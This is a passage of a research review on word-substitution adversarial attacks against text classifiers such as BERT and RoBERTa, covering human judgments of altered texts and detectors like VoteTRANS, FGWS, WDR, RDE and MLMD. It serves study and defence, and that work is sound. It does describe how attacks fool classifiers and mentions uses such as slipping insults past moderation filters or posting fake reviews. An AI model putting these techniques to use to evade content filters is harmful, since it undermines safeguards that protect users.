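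Suspecting a text is easier than finding the changed words. Dyrmishi and colleagues report that readers found 45.28% of the altered words when they did not know how many there were, and 52.38% when they did. Random choices would have found a little under a quarter, because about that share of the words had been changed on average. The 45.28% figure covers only texts that the reader had already called computer-altered. Multiplying it by the suspicion rate suggests that readers identified roughly 27% of the altered words across all the texts.

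Readers suspected 86.8% of the altered texts whose meaning they rated "not clear". They suspected only 25.5% of those they rated "very clear", about as often as they suspected original texts. The average clarity rating was 2.60 out of 4 for altered texts and 3.44 for originals.

The grammar results are harder to interpret. When participants compared the two versions, they reported that the attack had added grammatical errors to 40.6% of the texts. For texts shown on their own, Dyrmishi and colleagues report that readers who saw grammatical errors were suspicious less often (44.6%) than readers who saw none (73.0%). They conclude that grammatical errors do not explain suspicion.

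But the question on the form printed in the paper is "Does the text respect grammar rules?", so "yes" means the grammar is correct. If the analysis counted each "yes" as a report of an error, the result is reversed, and readers suspected 73.0% of the texts they considered ungrammatical. The same mistake would explain another strange result, that readers seemed to find fewer errors in texts with more changed words.

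### The same label without the same meaning

When there are only two classes, a reader who rejects the original label agrees with the classifier's new one. This happened with 44.6% of BAE's texts. In many of those cases, the attack had probably changed the opinion in the review, so the new label was correct. BAE's texts were also among the least suspicious, probably because its substitutes fit their context.

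Readers also disagreed with the official label on 11% of the original texts, so the attacks did not cause every disagreement over the altered texts. The disagreement rate was about 17 percentage points higher for altered texts than for originals. For four attacks (FGA, IGA, TextFooler and that of Kuleshov and colleagues), Dyrmishi and colleagues found no statistically significant difference from the originals.

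People are more likely to see the original sentiment in an altered text when the text is longer. Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, used IMDB reviews and a RoBERTa classifier. Independent raters judged that 93% of TextFooler's successful texts kept the original sentiment, compared with between 82% and 86% for BAE, a genetic attack and a particle-swarm attack. In one review, TextFooler changed "one of the dullest movies" to "one of the neatest movies", and the classifier changed its label to positive. Raters still gave the review the most negative score possible, and rated its naturalness 4.0 out of 5. The new phrase means nearly the opposite of the old one, but the rest of the review made the writer's opinion clear.

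The study was mainly meant to test whether people could write better adversarial texts than programs. Forty-three crowd workers replaced words in 170 reviews and were told to preserve meaning and grammar. They could see how important each word was to the classifier and how each change affected its prediction. They changed the predicted label in 48.8% of the reviews, but raters found the original sentiment in only 58% of those. Among successful texts, the human versions did not differ significantly in naturalness from those of any of the four programs.

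People needed an average of 10.9 queries for the texts that fooled the classifier and kept their sentiment, compared with 515 for TextFooler and about 141,000 for the particle-swarm attack. The human figure excludes the queries used to calculate word importance, so the real gap is smaller.

Asking people whether a substitution preserves meaning is a stricter test than asking them to judge sentiment. In *BERT is Robust!*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) asked crowd workers to judge single substitutions from four attacks. The workers saw a short fragment of the text before and after the change, with the changed word highlighted, and rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that the change preserved the meaning. The average rating was above 5 ("somewhat agree") for 24% of substitutions from TextFooler, 13% from PWWS, 7% from BERT-Attack and 3% from BAE. PWWS received much better ratings when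 workers saw only the two words, because many of its substitutes are related to the original word but wrong for the sentence.

An attack usually changes several words. To estimate how many complete texts kept their meaning, Hauser and colleagues required every substitution to be acceptable:

P(valid) ≈ Σ p(i) × q^i

Here p(i) is the share of successful attacks that change exactly i words, and q is the share of single substitutions that workers accepted. If q is 0.24, a text with one changed word has a 24% chance of being valid, and a text with three has a 0.24³, or 1.4%, chance. Averaging over the number of words each attack changed gives a valid share of about 4% for TextFooler's successful texts and about 1% for BAE's. Hauser and colleagues therefore conclude that 96% to 99% of successful attacks do not preserve meaning.

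This standard is demanding because one poor substitution makes a long review invalid, even if its message is still obvious. The formula also treats the substitutions in a text as independent, which they are not. Hauser and colleagues argue that their estimate is therefore too generous to the attacks, partly because readers are less likely to accept several changes together than each one alone. Their estimate is compatible with the finding that readers gave 85.9% of TextFooler's texts the right label, since a review can lose many details and still be plainly favourable.

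The wording of the question also affects the answers. Morris and colleagues point out that people tend to call two texts "similar" when the texts share most of their words, even if the meanings differ. They instead asked workers to rate from 1 to 5 whether the changes preserved the original meaning, and required an average of at least 4. TextFooler scored 3.28, and the genetic attack of Alzantot and colleagues scored 2.70.

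### Why poor substitutes pass the automatic checks

Asking people about every candidate would be slow and expensive, so attackers rely on automatic measures, as *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023) notes. In *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, Chiang and Lee (2022) examined both the substitutes and the measures.

The starting sample was 4,140 news texts that PWWS had altered to fool BERT. Of the 26,600 replaced words, only 20.2% were replaced by a synonym for the sense used in the text, while 75.4% were replaced by a synonym for some other sense and 3.8% by another form of the same word, such as a different tense.

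The other sources of substitutes contained even fewer synonyms. Among a word's 30 nearest neighbours in the counter-fitted embeddings, on average 0.22 were synonyms for the right sense of the word and 1.01 were synonyms for a wrong sense. For BERT's predictions of a hidden word, the averages were 0.08 and 0.36. These figures depend on WordNet's lists and on software that guesses the sense of each word, so they may exclude some acceptable substitutes, but they are consistent with the low ratings that Hauser and colleagues obtained from people.

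Sentence encoders filter out few of these words. Chiang and Lee replaced up to ten words of a news text with common words chosen at random, and the similarity score usually stayed around 0.80 or higher. Many attacks set the threshold at 0.85 or even lower. Antonyms lowered the score about as much as synonyms did. The score stays high mainly because most of the words are the same, which is also why people call such texts "similar".

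Hauser and colleagues found that people were more likely to accept a substitution when the word or sentence similarity score was high. But *The Ultimate Cookbook for Invisible Poison* (2025), a study of attacks that tamper with training data, found no strong correlation between human ratings and two automatic similarity scores on SST-2. One of those scores came from the encoder that TextFooler uses.

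Grammar checkers miss many errors too. Chiang and Lee took 1,039 news texts in which LanguageTool, an open-source checker, found no mistakes, and put an average of 4.37 verbs per text into the wrong form. LanguageTool then found an average of only 0.97 errors per text.

### Tighter constraints and attack success

To find out how many attacks would still succeed under better checks, Morris and colleagues built TFAdjusted (TF-adj), which searches as TextFooler does but accepts fewer substitutions. They chose its thresholds by asking people to rate word pairs and altered texts at different levels of similarity. They report that TextFooler uses a minimum word similarity of 0.5, lower than the 0.7 given in its paper, and they raised the minimum to 0.9. They also required a sentence similarity of at least 0.98, measured with a different encoder, and rejected any change that introduced an error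 LanguageTool could find. The target model was BERT.

| Test set | Meaning rating, TextFooler | Meaning rating, TFAdjusted | Success, TextFooler | Success, TFAdjusted | Success, TFAdjusted without the word threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% | 87.1% |
| Yelp | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% | 74.6% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% | 52.9% |

The success rate fell by 71 to 88 percentage points across these three collections and two collections of sentence pairs. The word threshold caused most of the fall. Removing the grammar check raised the success rate by only about one point, for example from 10.6% to 11.6% on Rotten Tomatoes.

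Workers also found it harder to distinguish TFAdjusted's sentences from originals, with 58.8% accuracy compared with 69.2% for TextFooler's. Some of the remaining attacks change very little. In one, replacing "film" with "films" in "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" changed BERT's label from negative to positive.

Chiang and Lee explain that changes of this kind are common in TFAdjusted's output because other forms of a word tend to be closer to it in the embedding space than its true synonyms are, so a higher threshold favours them. LanguageTool also misses many of the resulting errors. TFAdjusted's official rate of introduced grammatical errors is zero only because the errors are counted with LanguageTool.

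Morris and colleagues also tested whether a better search could make up for stricter constraints. On Rotten Tomatoes, TextFooler's greedy search succeeded on 91.1% of texts with the loose constraints and 10.6% with the strict ones. The genetic search succeeded on 95.0% and 12.0%, respectively. Changing the search changed the success rate by less than four points, compared with more than 80 for changing the constraints. A new attack may therefore report a higher success rate than an old one only because it accepts worse substitutes.

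People also face a trade-off between changing the classifier's label and preserving a text's meaning and grammar. In the study by Mozes and colleagues, crowd workers changed the label in 86% of reviews when they could ignore meaning and grammar, but in only 49% when they had to preserve both.

Even with its strict constraints, TFAdjusted fooled the rumour classifier of Chai and colleagues in more than half of its attempts. Attacks can also use better substitutes without giving up as much success. *Generating Valid and Natural Adversarial Examples with Large Language Models* (2023) used a large language model to choose the replacement words, and both human judges and GPT-4 preferred the results to those of earlier attacks. GPT-4's preference is weaker evidence than the human ratings, because a language model may not detect the same oddities as a person.

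### Hurried readers and automatic filters

A defender of the older attacks can reply that real readers do not inspect every word. Participants in the studies of suspicion knew that a computer had altered some of the texts and were asked to find them, yet they accepted about 40% of the altered texts as genuine. People not expecting tampering would presumably accept more, but neither study tested readers who were unaware or short of time.

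Changes may also be harder to notice in long documents than in the 50-word texts used in these experiments. *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025) studied research papers altered to mislead language models that write peer reviews. Human evaluators who knew that a paper had been attacked had difficulty finding the altered paragraph when the attack used synonym substitutions. In *PromptRobust* (2023), five volunteers compared 100 altered instructions for language models with the originals and judged at least 85% of them acceptable in meaning. This result is more favourable than that of Hauser and colleagues, but the group was small and did not have to say whether the instructions looked suspicious.

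In some systems, no person reads the text at the point of attack. *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2022) argues that researchers should judge attacks by the goals of real attackers and test them on security tasks. A person who wants to get an insult past a moderation filter needs the recipient to understand it, but may not care if the wording is strange. A phishing email must also look genuine, because awkward language is a common warning sign. Whether the changed words arouse suspicion therefore matters much more for the email than for the insult.

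Software also makes the first decision when text is checked for machine writing. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) reports that synonym substitution still works against detectors of machine-written text, and that simple preprocessing can reverse changes to individual characters but cannot recover the original words. It also describes the substitutions as preserving meaning, but the earlier human studies give reason to check that claim with readers, especially since a teacher or editor may read the text after the detector has passed it.

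The other two claims still matter when no person reads the text at the filter, because most attackers want their message to reach somebody eventually. An attacker who gets an insult past the filter has still failed if nobody finds it insulting anymore. Only an attacker who wants nothing beyond the wrong label, such as someone who posts fake reviews to shift an automatically calculated score, can ignore all three claims.

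## Why a fooled prediction is easy to undo

When an attack has fooled a classifier, changing one more word often restores the correct label. Label-change detectors depend on this, because they don't have the original text and can only test how further replacements affect the label. For example, the PWWS attack produced the review "A warm, laughable, charter film", which a CNN wrongly labelled negative. When Nguyen-Son and colleagues replaced "charter" with similar words such as "engage", the label often became positive again, but replacing "film" with "movie", "show" or "footage" left it negative.

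### The premises of the argument

The explanation for this pattern has four premises:

- Few versions of a text both keep its meaning and change its label.
- An attack stops as soon as it finds one.
- The version it finds therefore tends to lie just past the decision boundary, where the classifier's scores for two classes are equal.
- Replacing a perturbed word often takes the text back across the boundary, while an original text lies far enough away that replacing one word rarely changes its label.

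The invented review from the PWWS example fits this account. No single synonym changed the label of "Clever, touching little film". In the final version, "Cunning, touching trivial film", restoring either "little" or "clever" makes the label positive again.

A fooled prediction is easy to undo partly because of how greedy attacks work. If an attack stops at its first success, the text still had the correct label before the last substitution, so undoing that substitution always restores the label. In the CheckHARD experiments, 49.7% of the adversarial SST-2 texts had only one changed word, and undoing that change restores the original text.

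However, a detector doesn't have the original word. It has to try substitutes, which might include the original or a word with a similar effect. WordNet makes this more likely because its synonyms are mutual. If WordNet lists "trivial" for "little", it also lists "little" for "trivial".

The claim that few versions satisfy both conditions has less support. Nguyen-Son and colleagues argue for it with an AG News text about "a project to test wireless public transport". PWWS changed "test" to "tryout" and "wireless" to "radiocommunication", and the CNN's label changed from science and technology to business. Only the final version fooled the CNN, but this is true of any attack that stops at its first success, so the example does not show how many untested versions would also have worked. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019) points out that because a search does not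 try every allowed substitution, a classifier's accuracy under attack is only an upper limit on its true robustness.

Nearly every text seems to have at least one adversarial version. *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* reports that TextFooler, BAE, PWWS and the genetic attack IGA each fooled four transformer classifiers on between 61% and 85% of the SST-2 texts the classifiers had labelled correctly. At least one of the four attacks succeeded on 96% to 98% of the texts. The attacks' default constraints often let changes of meaning through, but the result still means that adversarial examples can be called few only in the sense that few versions of each text are adversarial.

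Most single-word replacements can be harmless. In *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2022), an attack designed to change as few words as possible needed an average of 4.52 substitutions to fool BERT on IMDB reviews, which average 215 words.

*ADDMU* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2022) provides better evidence that adversarial texts lie near the boundary. It measured the gap between a classifier's two highest class probabilities. The adversarial texts that an existing detector caught had small gaps, while those it missed had larger ones. The paper also tested a detector that flags any text whose top class probability is low, with the threshold set to flag 10% of original texts. When TextFooler attacked BERT, this detector caught 95.2% of the adversarial texts on AG News, 73.9% on Yelp and 64.0% on SST-2. Most of the adversarial texts therefore had a lower top probability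 than 90% of the originals, although on SST-2 more than a third did not.

### Label changes after one replacement

To compare the stability of labels, Nguyen-Son and colleagues took 500 texts from AG News and 500 from IMDB. Half of each set were originals, and the other half were texts that PWWS had altered to fool a CNN. For each word, they tried its synonyms one at a time and calculated the share that changed the label. For example, if six of a word's eight synonyms change the label, its rate is 75%. They kept only the highest rate from each text and plotted these rates in histograms, for the CNN alone and with a support model's labels included.

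The maximum was often lower for original texts than for adversarial ones on both datasets. This difference is expected from the argument, but it was measured with only one attack and one fairly weak target model.

VoteTRANS's detection results show roughly how large the difference is. VoteTRANS flags a text if, for any one word, at least half of the replacements tried change the predicted label. On AG News, using the CNN's labels alone, it flagged 94.8% of PWWS's texts. Its F1 of 95.2% implies that it also flagged about 4% of the originals.

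### The changed word or the whole text

Tuck and Verma (2025), in *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*, looked for instability in a model's internal representation of a text, without using the label. They average the numbers that the model's final layer produces for each piece of the text, which gives a single list, e. Then they hide one word behind a mask and calculate the list again. The sensitivity of word k is the cosine distance between the two lists:

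s_k = 1 − (e · e_k) / (‖e‖ ‖e_k‖)

Here e_k is the list for the text with word k hidden. The sensitivity is 0 if hiding the word doesn't change the list's direction, and it grows as the two lists diverge.

Tuck and Verma tested RoBERTa and a larger model, DeBERTa, on IMDB, AG News and Yelp. They used three attacks, TextFooler, BERT-Attack and DeepWordBug, the last of which changes characters within words, for a total of 18 combinations of dataset, model and attack. They masked 20 words per text, one at a time, and compared four ways of choosing the words. Gradients measure how strongly a small change to a word's embedding would affect the model's prediction error, while attention measures how much the model draws on each word when it processes the others.

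| How the 20 words were chosen | Mean sensitivity, original texts | Mean sensitivity, adversarial texts | Average ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 0.014 | 0.028 | 1.93 |
| Attention | 0.014 | 0.028 | 1.91 |
| Gradients and attention combined | 0.014 | 0.027 | 1.84 |
| At random | 0.013 | 0.026 | 1.88 |

On average, adversarial texts were 1.89 times as sensitive as originals, and they were more sensitive in 88.9% of the experiments.

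The result for random words suggests that most of this instability is spread across the whole text. If a tenth of the words were perturbed and only those were unusually sensitive, they would have to be about ten times as sensitive as ordinary words to raise the average of a random selection by a factor of 1.88. Choosing words by gradient, which places perturbed words near the top of the ranking, should then have produced a much higher ratio than random choice, but the two ratios were almost the same.

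Tuck and Verma conclude that adversarial texts are intrinsically unstable, whichever words are masked. They also state that perturbed words are disproportionately sensitive, but these averages do not show that, because they are for words in adversarial texts and words in original texts. Testing the claim would require comparing perturbed words with their unchanged neighbours.

The label tests point more clearly to individual words. In the CheckHARD experiments, in 64% to 80% of adversarial texts, the word whose replacements most often changed the label was a perturbed one. The two findings are compatible. A text near the boundary may be sensitive to many changes, but replacing a perturbed word is the most direct way to restore the original label because some of its substitutes resemble the original word.

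Tuck and Verma trained a BiLSTM, an LSTM that reads a sequence in both directions, to detect adversarial texts using sensitivity. For each word, it receives the sensitivity and an importance score, with zeros for words that were not masked. They trained it on 5,000 texts for each combination of dataset, model and attack, and tested it on 1,000, with equal numbers of original and adversarial texts. With words chosen by gradient, accuracy averaged 88.5% and ranged from 75.5% to 96.8%. Five of the 18 results, all for BERT-Attack, were below 85%, although Tuck and Verma describe the accuracy as over 85%.

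Accuracy averaged only 77.5% when the detector used random words. For TextFooler and BERT-Attack, methods that ranked the perturbed words higher also tended to detect more accurately, with rank correlations of 0.52 and 0.66. These results suggest that finding the perturbed words matters, but the random version also gives every chosen word the same importance score. Its lower accuracy could therefore come from losing either the best choice of words or the importance information.

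The method also needs labelled adversarial texts and access to the model's internal values, so it cannot protect a classifier that returns only hard labels.

### Original texts with fragile labels

Some original texts have unstable labels. Nguyen-Son and colleagues give the example of a Rotten Tomatoes review, "your children will be occupied for 72 minute", which DistilBERT correctly labelled negative. Of 39 one-word replacements, 29 changed the label to positive. PWWS altered the review to "your child will be occupied for 72 minutes", which DistilBERT labelled positive. Only one of 42 replacements changed that label.

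When the correct label holds for only a few wordings and most similar sentences get the incorrect one, a detector that checks for unstable predictions will tend to flag the original and pass the adversarial version. Such fragile originals caused 40.7% of the errors in an analysis that tested VoteTRANS against PWWS, with DistilBERT as the target model and RoBERTa as a support model.

Nguyen-Son and colleagues consider these texts relatively harmless because their sentiment is unclear and they are uncommon, making up 4.4% of the Rotten Tomatoes test texts and 1.2% of those from IMDB. The example is unclear in this way, since keeping children occupied could be mild praise or a way of saying that the film offers little else. Their rarity is less reassuring for a busy service, where 4.4% of the ordinary reviews could easily outnumber the real attacks.

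Low confidence does not reliably identify the texts that are easiest to attack. *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* ranks texts by the smallest change that lets an attack succeed, measured as a distance between embeddings. On SST-2, the target model's confidence identified the easiest texts with an F1 of 24.4%, compared with 46.1% for a small network trained for the purpose. The texts that were easy for TextFooler also differed from those that were easy for BAE, and the rank correlation between the two attacks was never above 0.17. Whether a label is fragile thus depends partly on the substitutes an attack uses, and a text that is stable under WordNet synonyms may be unstable under BERT's suggestions.

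### Attacks that continue to high confidence

An attacker can also keep replacing words past the boundary until the classifier is confident in the wrong label. Nguyen-Son and colleagues tested this by making PWWS continue until the CNN's confidence in a wrong class reached a set minimum. They compared VoteTRANS with WDR, a detector trained on how the classifier's scores change when words are removed. On AG News, the two had similar F1 scores up to a minimum confidence of 60%, but at 90%, VoteTRANS had an F1 of 79.2% and WDR 25.0%. On IMDB, VoteTRANS's lead grew from 4.2 to 18.4 percentage points as the minimum rose from 60% to 90%.

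The AG News comparison is weak evidence because only 71 adversarial texts reached 80% confidence and only 19 reached 90%. With 19 adversarial texts, a single run can give an F1 of 79.2% only if VoteTRANS flagged all 19 and ten originals. If the test included only the 19 matching originals, VoteTRANS wrongly flagged more than half of them. A plausible reason is that the texts PWWS can push to 90% confidence in the wrong class often had labels that were easy to change to begin with.

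Yin and colleagues ran a much larger test, with 400 to 4,000 texts per dataset. They made existing attacks continue until the classifier's confidence in the wrong label was at least 90%, about the same as its average confidence on original texts. The extra changes hardly affected human ratings of whether the meaning had survived, which fell from 3.96 to 3.90 out of 5 on SST-2. The table shows the true positive rates of four detectors against TextFooler, with BERT as the target model and thresholds that allowed at most 10% false positives.

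| What the detector uses | SST-2, usual attack | SST-2, high confidence | Yelp, usual attack | Yelp, high confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 64.0% | 31.2% | 73.9% | 66.0% |
| Density of internal features | 62.9% | 31.9% | 72.0% | 31.5% |
| Rare words | 62.9% | 61.8% | 67.1% | 72.2% |
| ADDMU | 67.1% | 62.0% | 78.7% | 72.8% |

ADDMU, the detector that Yin and colleagues designed, combines two tests of uncertainty. One repeats the prediction with random parts of the network switched off and measures how much the probabilities vary. The other makes 100 copies of the text, hides between 10% and 40% of the words at random, and calculates

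DU = (1/N) Σ (1 − p_y(x_i))

where N is the number of copies, x_i is one of them, and p_y is the probability of the label that the classifier gave the complete text. DU is high if that probability falls when words are missing.

ADDMU's results suggest that an adversarial text can remain unstable even when the classifier is confident. But ADDMU uses probabilities, which can fall a long way without changing the predicted label, so these results do not show that a detector based on label changes would work as well.

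Instability also disappears when an attack changes the meaning of the text. Yin and colleagues asked crowd workers to relabel texts that BAE had altered on SST-2. The workers gave the opposite sentiment to 59.7% of the texts that ADDMU missed, compared with 13.6% of those it caught. In one of the missed texts, BAE had changed "a bright sheen" to "a bad sheen". The new sentence is negative, so the classifier's new label is correct and there is no reason for it to be unstable.

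## Detectors based on rare words, confidence scores and internal features

Besides a fragile label, signs of an attack may include rare words, words that fit their context badly, and unusual confidence scores or internal values in the target model. Researchers have built detectors around each of these signs, and most of these detectors need more information from the target model than a hard label.

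### Words that do not fit their context

Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Discriminate Perturbations for Blocking Adversarial Attacks in Text Classification*, trained BERT to classify each word in a text as original or altered. Their system, DISP, classifies a word using the 768 numbers that BERT computes for it in its context. The training texts contained five kinds of alteration: an inserted character, a deleted character, two swapped characters, a random word, and a word from the ten nearest neighbours in an embedding space.

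DISP detected misspellings much better than substituted words. On SST-2, its F1 was 92.8% for words with an inserted character, 73.3% for random substitutes and 51.5% for near-neighbour substitutes. On IMDB, its F1 for near-neighbour substitutes was 20.4%, and about four in five of the words it marked had not been changed. These scores are calculated over individual words, and a long review contains hundreds of unchanged words that DISP could wrongly mark.

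Mozes and colleagues tested DISP on whole texts that PWWS had altered to fool RoBERTa. DISP flagged 66.2% of the adversarial IMDB reviews and 9.4% of the original reviews. In the altered review that began "a impertinent odoriferous and playful romantic comedy", DISP replaced "impertinent" and the harmless word "a", but not "odoriferous".

A general-purpose language model can also measure how unusual a text is, without any training on attacks. The usual measure is perplexity:

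PPL = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(w_i | w_1, …, w_(i−1)))

Here n is the number of words and p is the probability that the model gives to each word, given the words before it. Less predictable words produce higher perplexity. *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Yoo, Jang and colleagues, 2022) calculated perplexity with GPT-2 and set a threshold that flagged 10% of original texts. When the attacks targeted BERT on IMDB reviews, this caught 48.7% of TextFooler's texts and 27.0% of BAE's. BAE picks words that a language model already rates as likely, so they tend to raise perplexity less, and many genuine reviews contain odd wording that raises theirs.

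### Replacing rare words with common ones

Word-substitution attacks tend to replace common words with rare ones. Mozes and colleagues measured this by taking the natural logarithm of each word's count in the classifier's training data. When PWWS attacked RoBERTa on IMDB, the average was 6.9 for the words it replaced and 4.4 for their substitutes, which means the substitutes were typically about 12 times rarer.

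This can happen even when the attack does not seek out rare words. Mozes and colleagues also replaced random words with random WordNet synonyms, and the difference grew to 4.2. The main cause is probably that most synonyms of a common word are less common than the word itself.

Their detector, FGWS (frequency-guided word substitutions), reverses this tendency in four steps:

1. It selects every word whose log frequency is below a threshold δ.
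2. It collects each selected word's WordNet synonyms and its six or eight nearest neighbours in an embedding space, and picks the most frequent of these candidates.
3. It replaces the selected word if the candidate is more frequent.
4. It flags the text if f(X)_y − f(X')_y > γ.

In the last step, X is the incoming text, X' is the version with common words, y is the label the classifier gave to X, f(X)_y is the classifier's confidence in that label, and γ is a second threshold.

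For example, RoBERTa labelled the "impertinent odoriferous" review negative with a confidence of 0.563. FGWS replaced "impertinent" with "smart" and "odoriferous" with "sweet", which happened to restore the original text. RoBERTa's confidence in "positive" was then 0.999, so its confidence in "negative" was 0.001. The difference is 0.563 − 0.001 = 0.562, so FGWS would flag the review at any γ below that. If a text contains no rare words, X' is the same as X, so the difference is zero and FGWS cannot flag the text.

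FGWS had a higher true positive rate than DISP in six of eight comparisons, at similar false positive rates, but its detection rate depends heavily on the attack. On SST-2 sentences altered to fool BERT, Yoo and colleagues found that it caught 79.9% of PWWS's texts but only 34.7% of BAE's, because BAE uses a masked language model, which often suggests common words. An attacker could also avoid rare words deliberately. When Mozes and colleagues allowed only substitutes as frequent as the original words, the attacks were much less successful because they had fewer candidates.

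### Changes in confidence when a word is hidden

Mosca, Rando-Ramirez and colleagues (2022), in *That Is a Suspicious Reaction!*, measured how the target model reacts to the loss of each word. Their word-level differential reaction (WDR) is

WDR(x_i, f) = f(x∖x_i)_y* − max f(x∖x_i)_y, taken over all y ≠ y*

Here x∖x_i is the text with word x_i replaced by an unknown-word marker, y* is the label predicted for the complete text, and f gives the raw score of each class before softmax. The result is the score of y* minus the highest score among the other classes, with x_i hidden.

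One of their examples is a negative film review. The attack changed "the worst trash" to "the tough trash" and "a sick joke" to "a silly joke", and the classifier labelled the altered review positive. With "tough" hidden, the raw scores were −1.50 for positive and 2.14 for negative, so the lead of "positive" was −1.50 − 2.14 = −3.64. The table gives the lead with each of several words in the altered review hidden.

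| Hidden word | Changed by the attack | Lead of "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 4.02 |
| realized | No | 2.43 |
| absolutely | No | 0.79 |
| silly | Yes | −2.75 |
| tough | Yes | −3.64 |

A negative lead means that hiding the word changes the label, as it does here for both perturbed words. The size of the lead is also informative. Hiding "absolutely", which was in the original review, reduces the lead from 4.02 to 0.79. In the unaltered review, hiding it hardly changed the lead, and even hiding "worst" only halved it.

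The WDR detector sorts these values, pads the list with zeros to a fixed length, and passes it to a set of small decision trees. Mosca and colleagues trained the trees on 1,500 original IMDB reviews and 1,500 that PWWS had altered to fool DistilBERT. On new texts from the same source, the detector had an F1 of 92.1%. Without retraining, it reached 94.2% against TextFooler and 88.0% against BAE. Its F1 was lower than FGWS's in only five of 28 test settings.

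The same detector did worst on short texts. Against PWWS on Rotten Tomatoes sentences, its F1 was 74.1% even though it caught 85.1% of the adversarial sentences, which implies that it also flagged more than a third of the originals. Mosca and colleagues explain that a short sentence may contain only a few words that matter for its label, so an ordinary word can have as much influence as a perturbed one.

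Comparing classifiers' confidence scores can also expose an unusual one. *SEPP* (Nguyen-Son, Hidano and colleagues, 2021) compared a CNN's score for its predicted class with four other classifiers' scores for that class. For a negative review that PWWS had altered, the CNN gave "positive" a score of 0.68, while the others gave it between 0.11 and 0.33. Before the alteration, all five had labelled the review negative, and the other four scores were within 0.17 of the CNN's.

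SEPP passes these differences to a small neural network, along with the number of classifiers whose hard label differs from the CNN's. Nguyen-Son and colleagues, several of whom later worked on CheckHARD and VoteTRANS, report a detection rate of 96.3% for PWWS on IMDB. The method relies on the altered text failing to fool the other classifiers. An unaltered review that only the CNN misclassified produced the same pattern of disagreement, so the pattern can indicate an ordinary error as well as an attack.

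### How typical the internal features are

Just before its last layer, BERT represents a whole text as 768 numbers, called its features. RDE (robust density estimation), the detector that Yoo and colleagues designed, measures how typical these numbers are of the texts on which the classifier was built. For each class k, it models the features z with a Gaussian distribution:

p(z | k) ∝ exp(−½ (z − μ_k)ᵀ Σ_k⁻¹ (z − μ_k))

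The vector μ_k is the centre of the class, and the matrix Σ_k describes how widely the class's texts spread in each direction. A text far from the centre has a low density, and RDE flags texts whose density falls below a threshold.

Estimating μ_k and Σ_k directly works poorly because many of the 768 numbers are nearly redundant, which makes the calculation unstable, and because a few unusual training texts can pull the centre away from the rest. RDE first condenses the features into 100 combinations that account for most of the variation. It then estimates μ_k and Σ_k from the most tightly clustered subset of the training texts, by default slightly more than half of them.

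The table gives true positive rates with BERT as the target model and a false positive rate of 10%.

| Detector | IMDB, TextFooler | IMDB, PWWS | IMDB, BAE | SST-2, TextFooler | SST-2, PWWS | SST-2, BAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 48.7% | 37.8% | 27.0% | 31.7% | 29.2% | 22.2% |
| FGWS | 84.6% | 88.2% | 62.1% | 60.8% | 79.9% | 34.7% |
| Simple Gaussian | 86.3% | 75.7% | 81.8% | 33.3% | 23.2% | 32.6% |
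| RDE | 96.6% | 87.8% | 93.8% | 66.1% | 54.3% | 48.0% |

The two corrections made a large difference, especially on SST-2. RDE still missed about half of the texts from PWWS and BAE on that dataset, and Yoo and colleagues suggest that short sentences may be the reason. Rare words were a better sign of PWWS than unusual features were.

RDE also caught 98.8% of the IMDB reviews that TFAdjusted altered. Readers found that attack's changes harder to spot than TextFooler's, so a change that people overlook can still stand out in the model's features.

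An attack that continues past the decision boundary can make the features more typical of the wrong class. Yin and colleagues' high-confidence attacks greatly reduced the detection rate of a density method. When Yoo and colleagues made TextFooler continue in a similar way on IMDB, RDE's AUC fell only from 97.7% to 94.7%, so the loss in detection probably depends on how far past the boundary the attack goes.

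### Masking the most influential words

GradMask, which Moon, Joty and Chi introduced in 2022, uses gradients to find the words that most influence the prediction. It masks one or more of them and checks how far the classifier's confidence falls. This takes only two passes through the classifier, whereas WDR needs one for every word, but the detector must have access to the classifier's parameters.

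Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Gradient-Guided Masked Language Model to Detect Textual Adversarial Attacks*, compared GradMask with a detector of their own, MLMD. MLMD masks each word in turn and has RoBERTa suggest three words for the gap. It then calculates the share of the resulting texts that receive a different label:

S(x) = (1/(n × k)) Σ_i Σ_j 1[F(u_ij) ≠ F(x)]

Here n is the number of words, k is the number of suggestions per gap, u_ij is the text with the j-th suggestion in the i-th gap, and the bracket equals 1 if the label changes and 0 otherwise. A hypothetical 40-word text with three suggestions per gap has 120 versions. If the label changes for 18 of them, S is 0.15. The basic version of MLMD needs only hard labels from the target model, so it is also a label-change detector, but its substitutes come from a language model instead of a list of synonyms.

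The table shows F1 scores against PWWS. Each test used 500 original and 500 adversarial texts.

| Detector | AG News, BERT | AG News, CNN | IMDB, BERT | IMDB, CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGWS | 88.5% | 89.5% | 88.1% | 90.5% |
| WDR | 95.9% | 91.1% | 95.0% | 85.1% |
| GradMask | 95.5% | 83.6% | 94.3% | 78.9% |
| MLMD | 96.1% | 96.5% | 94.5% | 90.3% |

GradMask did well with BERT but much worse with the CNN, and it was also weak with an LSTM. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the models' confidence scores. BERT usually gives its predicted class a very high score, so a change after masking is easy to see. A CNN's scores are more moderate, which leaves less difference between original and adversarial texts.

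MLMD matched or nearly matched the best detector in all four columns, although it uses less information about the target model than the others. Its results fit Tuck and Verma's finding that instability spreads across the whole text. In AG News texts that TextFooler had altered to fool BERT, about 54% of the words had at least one suggested replacement that changed the label.

Zhang and colleagues also built GradMLMD, a version of MLMD that makes fewer queries by using gradients to choose the most influential 30% of the words and testing only those. Its F1 was noticeably lower than MLMD's in five of 48 settings, including a drop of 1.1 percentage points for PWWS against an LSTM on AG News. GradMLMD therefore saves queries with little loss of accuracy, but unlike MLMD, it needs access to the model's internals to compute the gradients.

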